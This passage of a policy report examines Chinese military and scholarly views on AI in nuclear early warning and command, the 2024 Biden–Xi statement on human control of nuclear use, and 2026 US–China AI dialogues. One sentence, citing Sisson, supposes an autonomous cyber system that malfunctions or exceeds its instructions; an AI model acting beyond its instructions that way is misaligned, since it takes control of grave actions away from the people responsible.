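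Chinese experts have overestimated American AI before. In an earlier study, CSET researchers found that these experts sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The researchers compared this to the Cold War "missile gap," when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Such a mistake can be dangerous if it leads China to prepare its own forces to launch more quickly.

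### Cyberattacks on nuclear systems

Analysts at NUDT wrote in October 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use the weapons. As Richter explains their argument, the victim would struggle to detect the attack, warn anyone and work out who was responsible in the time available. The problem is worse for a country that plans to launch on warning, because its leaders already have only minutes to decide.

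AI can help attackers search large systems for undiscovered weaknesses and rewrite malicious code to avoid detection. Chinese writers also worry that terrorists or third countries could use such tools to turn nuclear powers against each other. A November 2020 article from a Chinese center for Canadian studies cited as a precedent the efforts under Presidents Bush and Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons program with cyberattacks.

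Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses and spot intruders. Some Chinese authors therefore expect an endless race in which each side looks for weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems and fixes its own. The 2021 *Journal of Intelligence* article recommended backup networks, defenses designed for each facility and layouts that are harder for an enemy to map. Backups seem especially useful in a crisis, because a leader who can still give orders after losing one network has less reason to launch early.

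American experts share the concern about attribution. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, want both governments to prepare for such a case.

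### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

In a conventional war, the United States would want to destroy the radars and communications that guide China's conventional missiles. If China's nuclear forces depend on some of the same equipment, Beijing might see such an attack as preparation for a nuclear first strike. AI could increase this risk by helping drone swarms and precision weapons find and reach more of these targets.

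A Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, in April 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. The United States retired its nuclear Tomahawks more than a decade ago, but it is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

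China may not plan to respond to cruise missiles or bombers with a nuclear launch on warning. Both give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so they are hard to confirm by satellite. The NDU textbook counts both as targets for strategic early warning, but Richter and Tom find that PLA researchers discuss detecting them mainly as a step toward shooting them down. If practice follows the research, a wrongly identified cruise missile is more likely to trigger air defenses than nuclear retaliation.

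### Automated retaliation and the human commander

A country that fears losing its leaders or its communications in a first strike could let a machine retaliate. An expert writing in PLA Daily on July 20, 2021 cautioned against developing such systems, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show incoming Soviet missiles, but officers checked with the warning sensors and found no attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. An automated system that acted on the first report alone could have started a war either time. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system.

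PLA Daily applies the same principle to military command in general. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number that explicitly gave human commanders the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513 a year, so relative to the paper's AI coverage the rise was only from just under 5% to about 6%.

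The newspaper's main reason, set out in a 2025 article, is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. In this view, AI can sort data and draft options, and commanders can let it act within limits as long as they can step in. Lim takes this as evidence of a position the PLA has publicly committed to, not of what officers privately believe. The articles are also about command in general, so they don't show how China would handle a nuclear warning.

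A human commander is a weaker safeguard if AI has already selected the information that person sees. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Petrov could doubt his computer's warning partly because he knew how the system worked and what a real attack should look like.

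China's top command has lost much of its experience. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022, only one remains, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts the PLA's commanders and hopes AI can make up for their shortcomings. Whatever Xi's motives, the removals leave fewer experienced officers at the top who could tell him that a warning looks wrong.

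## How do these views fit the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control?

Most of these views fit the statement easily. It covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the PLA authors who discuss that decision also want a person to make it. But Chinese scholars argue mainly about what AI should do earlier, when officers are detecting an attack or working out their options, and the statement doesn't limit those uses.

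### What the two governments said

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House summary of the meeting, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The readout contains nothing else about military AI. The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. It records a shared view without promising any particular action.

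Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters at a White House briefing in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before. He called human control a basic principle to build on and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

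China's readout, dated November 17, also includes the nuclear sentence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that it is the last sentence of the main text. Earlier reports had described Washington pushing a reluctant Beijing to agree, and the institute thinks the placement may reflect that reluctance. But the order of topics in a diplomatic summary is weak evidence of what a government wants. Beijing's decision to publish the sentence matters more, since it could have left it out and let only the American readout include it.

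### What the statement leaves open

Philip Reiner has said that AI will shape the information leaders see, and the statement's largest gap is that it doesn't address this. Suppose an AI warning system reports 40 incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation. The leader has five minutes to decide and no independent way to check the report, so he follows the recommendation. Because a person made the decision, both governments could say they had kept to the statement.

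Stated American policy was already broader than the Lima statement. According to Saalman, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing", which has no equivalent in the Lima sentence on human control, could cover much of the work of early warning.

The statement is also unclear about decisions that a leader makes in advance. In a crisis, a leader could switch on a system that would retaliate automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital. One government might call that human control because a person turned the system on, while another might say that the machine made the decision to launch.

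The statement also doesn't specify which human must decide. This probably matters less in China, where the Party insists on central control. Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which found that the Central Military Commission holds authority over nuclear weapons. In a nuclear campaign, the commission would most likely send its orders directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. Beijing therefore committed to little that it did not already want when it promised to keep people in charge of the final decision.

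The statement also doesn't cover AI that finds targets. If American software located most of China's mobile launchers and an American president then ordered an attack on them, a human would still have made the decision. The statement therefore doesn't protect against the danger that worries Chinese scholars most, which is losing the forces China would need to strike back.

Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as China's CJ-10 cruise missile, raise another difficulty. Saalman points out that Washington accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions but prefers the looser phrase "human judgement" for conventional weapons. If both countries followed the American approach, the standard for such a missile would depend on its warhead, which the other side could not see.

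Finally, neither readout sets up any way to check compliance, and a nuclear power would hardly let its rival inspect its launch procedures.

### How the scholars' arguments compare

The 2021 PLA Daily article that cautioned against automated retaliation is consistent with the statement. The newspaper's wider position on command goes further by giving human commanders the final say over conventional operations too.

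The proposals to have AI screen warnings or suggest responses are also compatible with the statement, because they leave the decision to a leader. Even a fused warning system that hid a disagreement between two sensors would comply, as long as a person gave the order.

The dangers that PLA authors describe, such as cyberattacks on nuclear systems and faster American decisions, could arise even if both countries followed the statement, because a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but with less time or worse information.

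The NDU textbook, the NUDT article on cyberattacks and the PLA Daily warning about automated retaliation had all appeared by the end of 2021, so none of them was written in response to the 2024 statement. Their agreement with it doesn't mean that the scholars influenced it, either.

Saalman found Chinese scientific papers that stress human control over nuclear decisions. The papers come from a long list of institutions that includes AMS and NUDT but not NDU, and she does not specify which of them made this point. Her findings therefore don't establish how any PLA institution views the Biden–Xi statement.

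### China's official position

China called for human control of weapons before the Lima meeting, but in more general terms. The table follows Saalman's account up to 2025, and its last entry comes from AsiaOne.

| Date | Occasion | What China called for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper at the United Nations | Human control of "relevant weapon systems", with people able to suspend them at any time |
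| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially from major countries |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems", with humans taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| June 2026 | Disarmament ambassador Shen Jian at a UN meeting in Geneva | Weapons that remain under human control |

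The 2024 entry is the only one that singles out nuclear weapons. The documents of 2021 and 2023 did not specify which weapons needed human control, and the 2025 white paper went back to the word "relevant". China may not intend that word to cover every weapon. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons in 2024, it distinguished "unacceptable" systems, which would need a legal ban, from "acceptable" ones, which would need only measures to reduce their risks.

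China has also endorsed neither of the main international declarations on the subject, which came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Saalman counts 58 signatories to the 2023 Call to Action, which includes human oversight of military AI, and 63 countries behind the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which emphasizes human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The Blueprint came out of a summit in Seoul in September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting. At the White House briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He declined to speak for China and said only that the two governments had reached this agreement since their previous summit, in November 2023. Since China accepted the nuclear principle so soon after Seoul, it probably objected to something else in the Blueprint, or to the forum itself, REAIM, which Saalman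 describes as Western-driven even when South Korea co-hosts it.

### Retreat or consistency?

Saalman sees the return to "relevant weapon systems" as one sign that China's posture is "subject to ambiguity and change". Beijing accepted a specific limit in 2024, and a year later it chose words that let it decide which weapons count. Her case is stronger because the 2025 white paper would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence. The paper was about arms control and discussed both military AI and China's nuclear forces, including their early warning, command and "rapid response".

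But China's position may not have changed at all. It has called for human control of weapons since 2021, presumably including nuclear ones. The American readout gives this interpretation some support, because its second sentence, about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", repeats a phrase from China's 2021 position paper almost word for word. Washington may have brought the nuclear sentence to Lima, and Beijing the general one. If so, China's later documents returned to the wording it already preferred.

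The general formula is stronger than the nuclear one in some ways. It would cover a missile like the CJ-10 whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional, and the 2021 version called for people to be able to stop a weapon at any time. The white paper's emphasis on "ultimate responsibility" also matches PLA Daily's main argument for human commanders. However, a computer that combines radar and satellite data isn't obviously a weapon system, so the general formula may leave the use of AI in early warning as unsettled as the Lima sentence does.

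It seems most likely that Beijing still accepts the nuclear principle but wants to avoid committing to how it will apply it. China has not withdrawn the sentence in the 2024 statement, but it left the sentence out of a white paper on arms control, which a government with no reservations would have had little reason to do. The omission did not breach any obligation, because the sentence does not require China to report on it.

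American policy may be shifting as well. Saalman notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, and that the administration published no nuclear posture review that year. So it is unclear how firmly Washington still holds to its 2022 promise to keep humans in the loop.

### Talks and proposals in 2026

The Lima statement grew out of talks on AI that the two governments held in May 2024. They held official talks on AI again in 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced on September 24, 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

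Xi was then on a state visit to the United States, during which the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

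The two governments use different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue. The descriptions are nearly identical apart from the name, and neither mentions nuclear weapons.

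US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience in November that work on a new round had begun, and that the channels would let each country warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. The Russian news agency Sputnik's report of his remarks leaves it unclear whether the delegations had already met. An incident channel could help if an AI system disrupted a nuclear command network, but it would not settle what human control means, and trade officials are unlikely to resolve that question.

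Earlier in September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University had proposed more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

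Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. That definition would fix one of the Lima statement's main weaknesses. The bans would also cover the cyberattacks that NUDT analysts feared, at least those that no human had ordered. But a government could obey both bans and still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way.

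Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to explain what had happened if one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other mistook the response for an attack. The existing hotline gives reason to doubt that this would work. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. A nuclear warning would leave only minutes to talk, but Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

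Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and very different offices might handle them in each country. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security.

### The Shenzhen summit

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Stan reported in *'Always under human control'* (2026) that Xi had used the same general language in September. This language applies to all AI, so it is broader than anything in the table above and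 harder to turn into a rule for nuclear forces.

The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the account, the phrase covers the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and Taiwan, although it sounds like an arms control term. Many Chinese international relations scholars prefer this broad sense of "strategic stability". An action plan based on it need not deal with nuclear weapons.

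Xi and Trump discussed nuclear weapons separately that day, in a meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) said the meeting could be a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op". In the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

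The declaration does not mention AI or human control. The new nuclear dialogue would be a natural place to discuss both, and it would include Russia, which had no part in the Lima statement. The three leaders set no date or detailed agenda for the dialogue.
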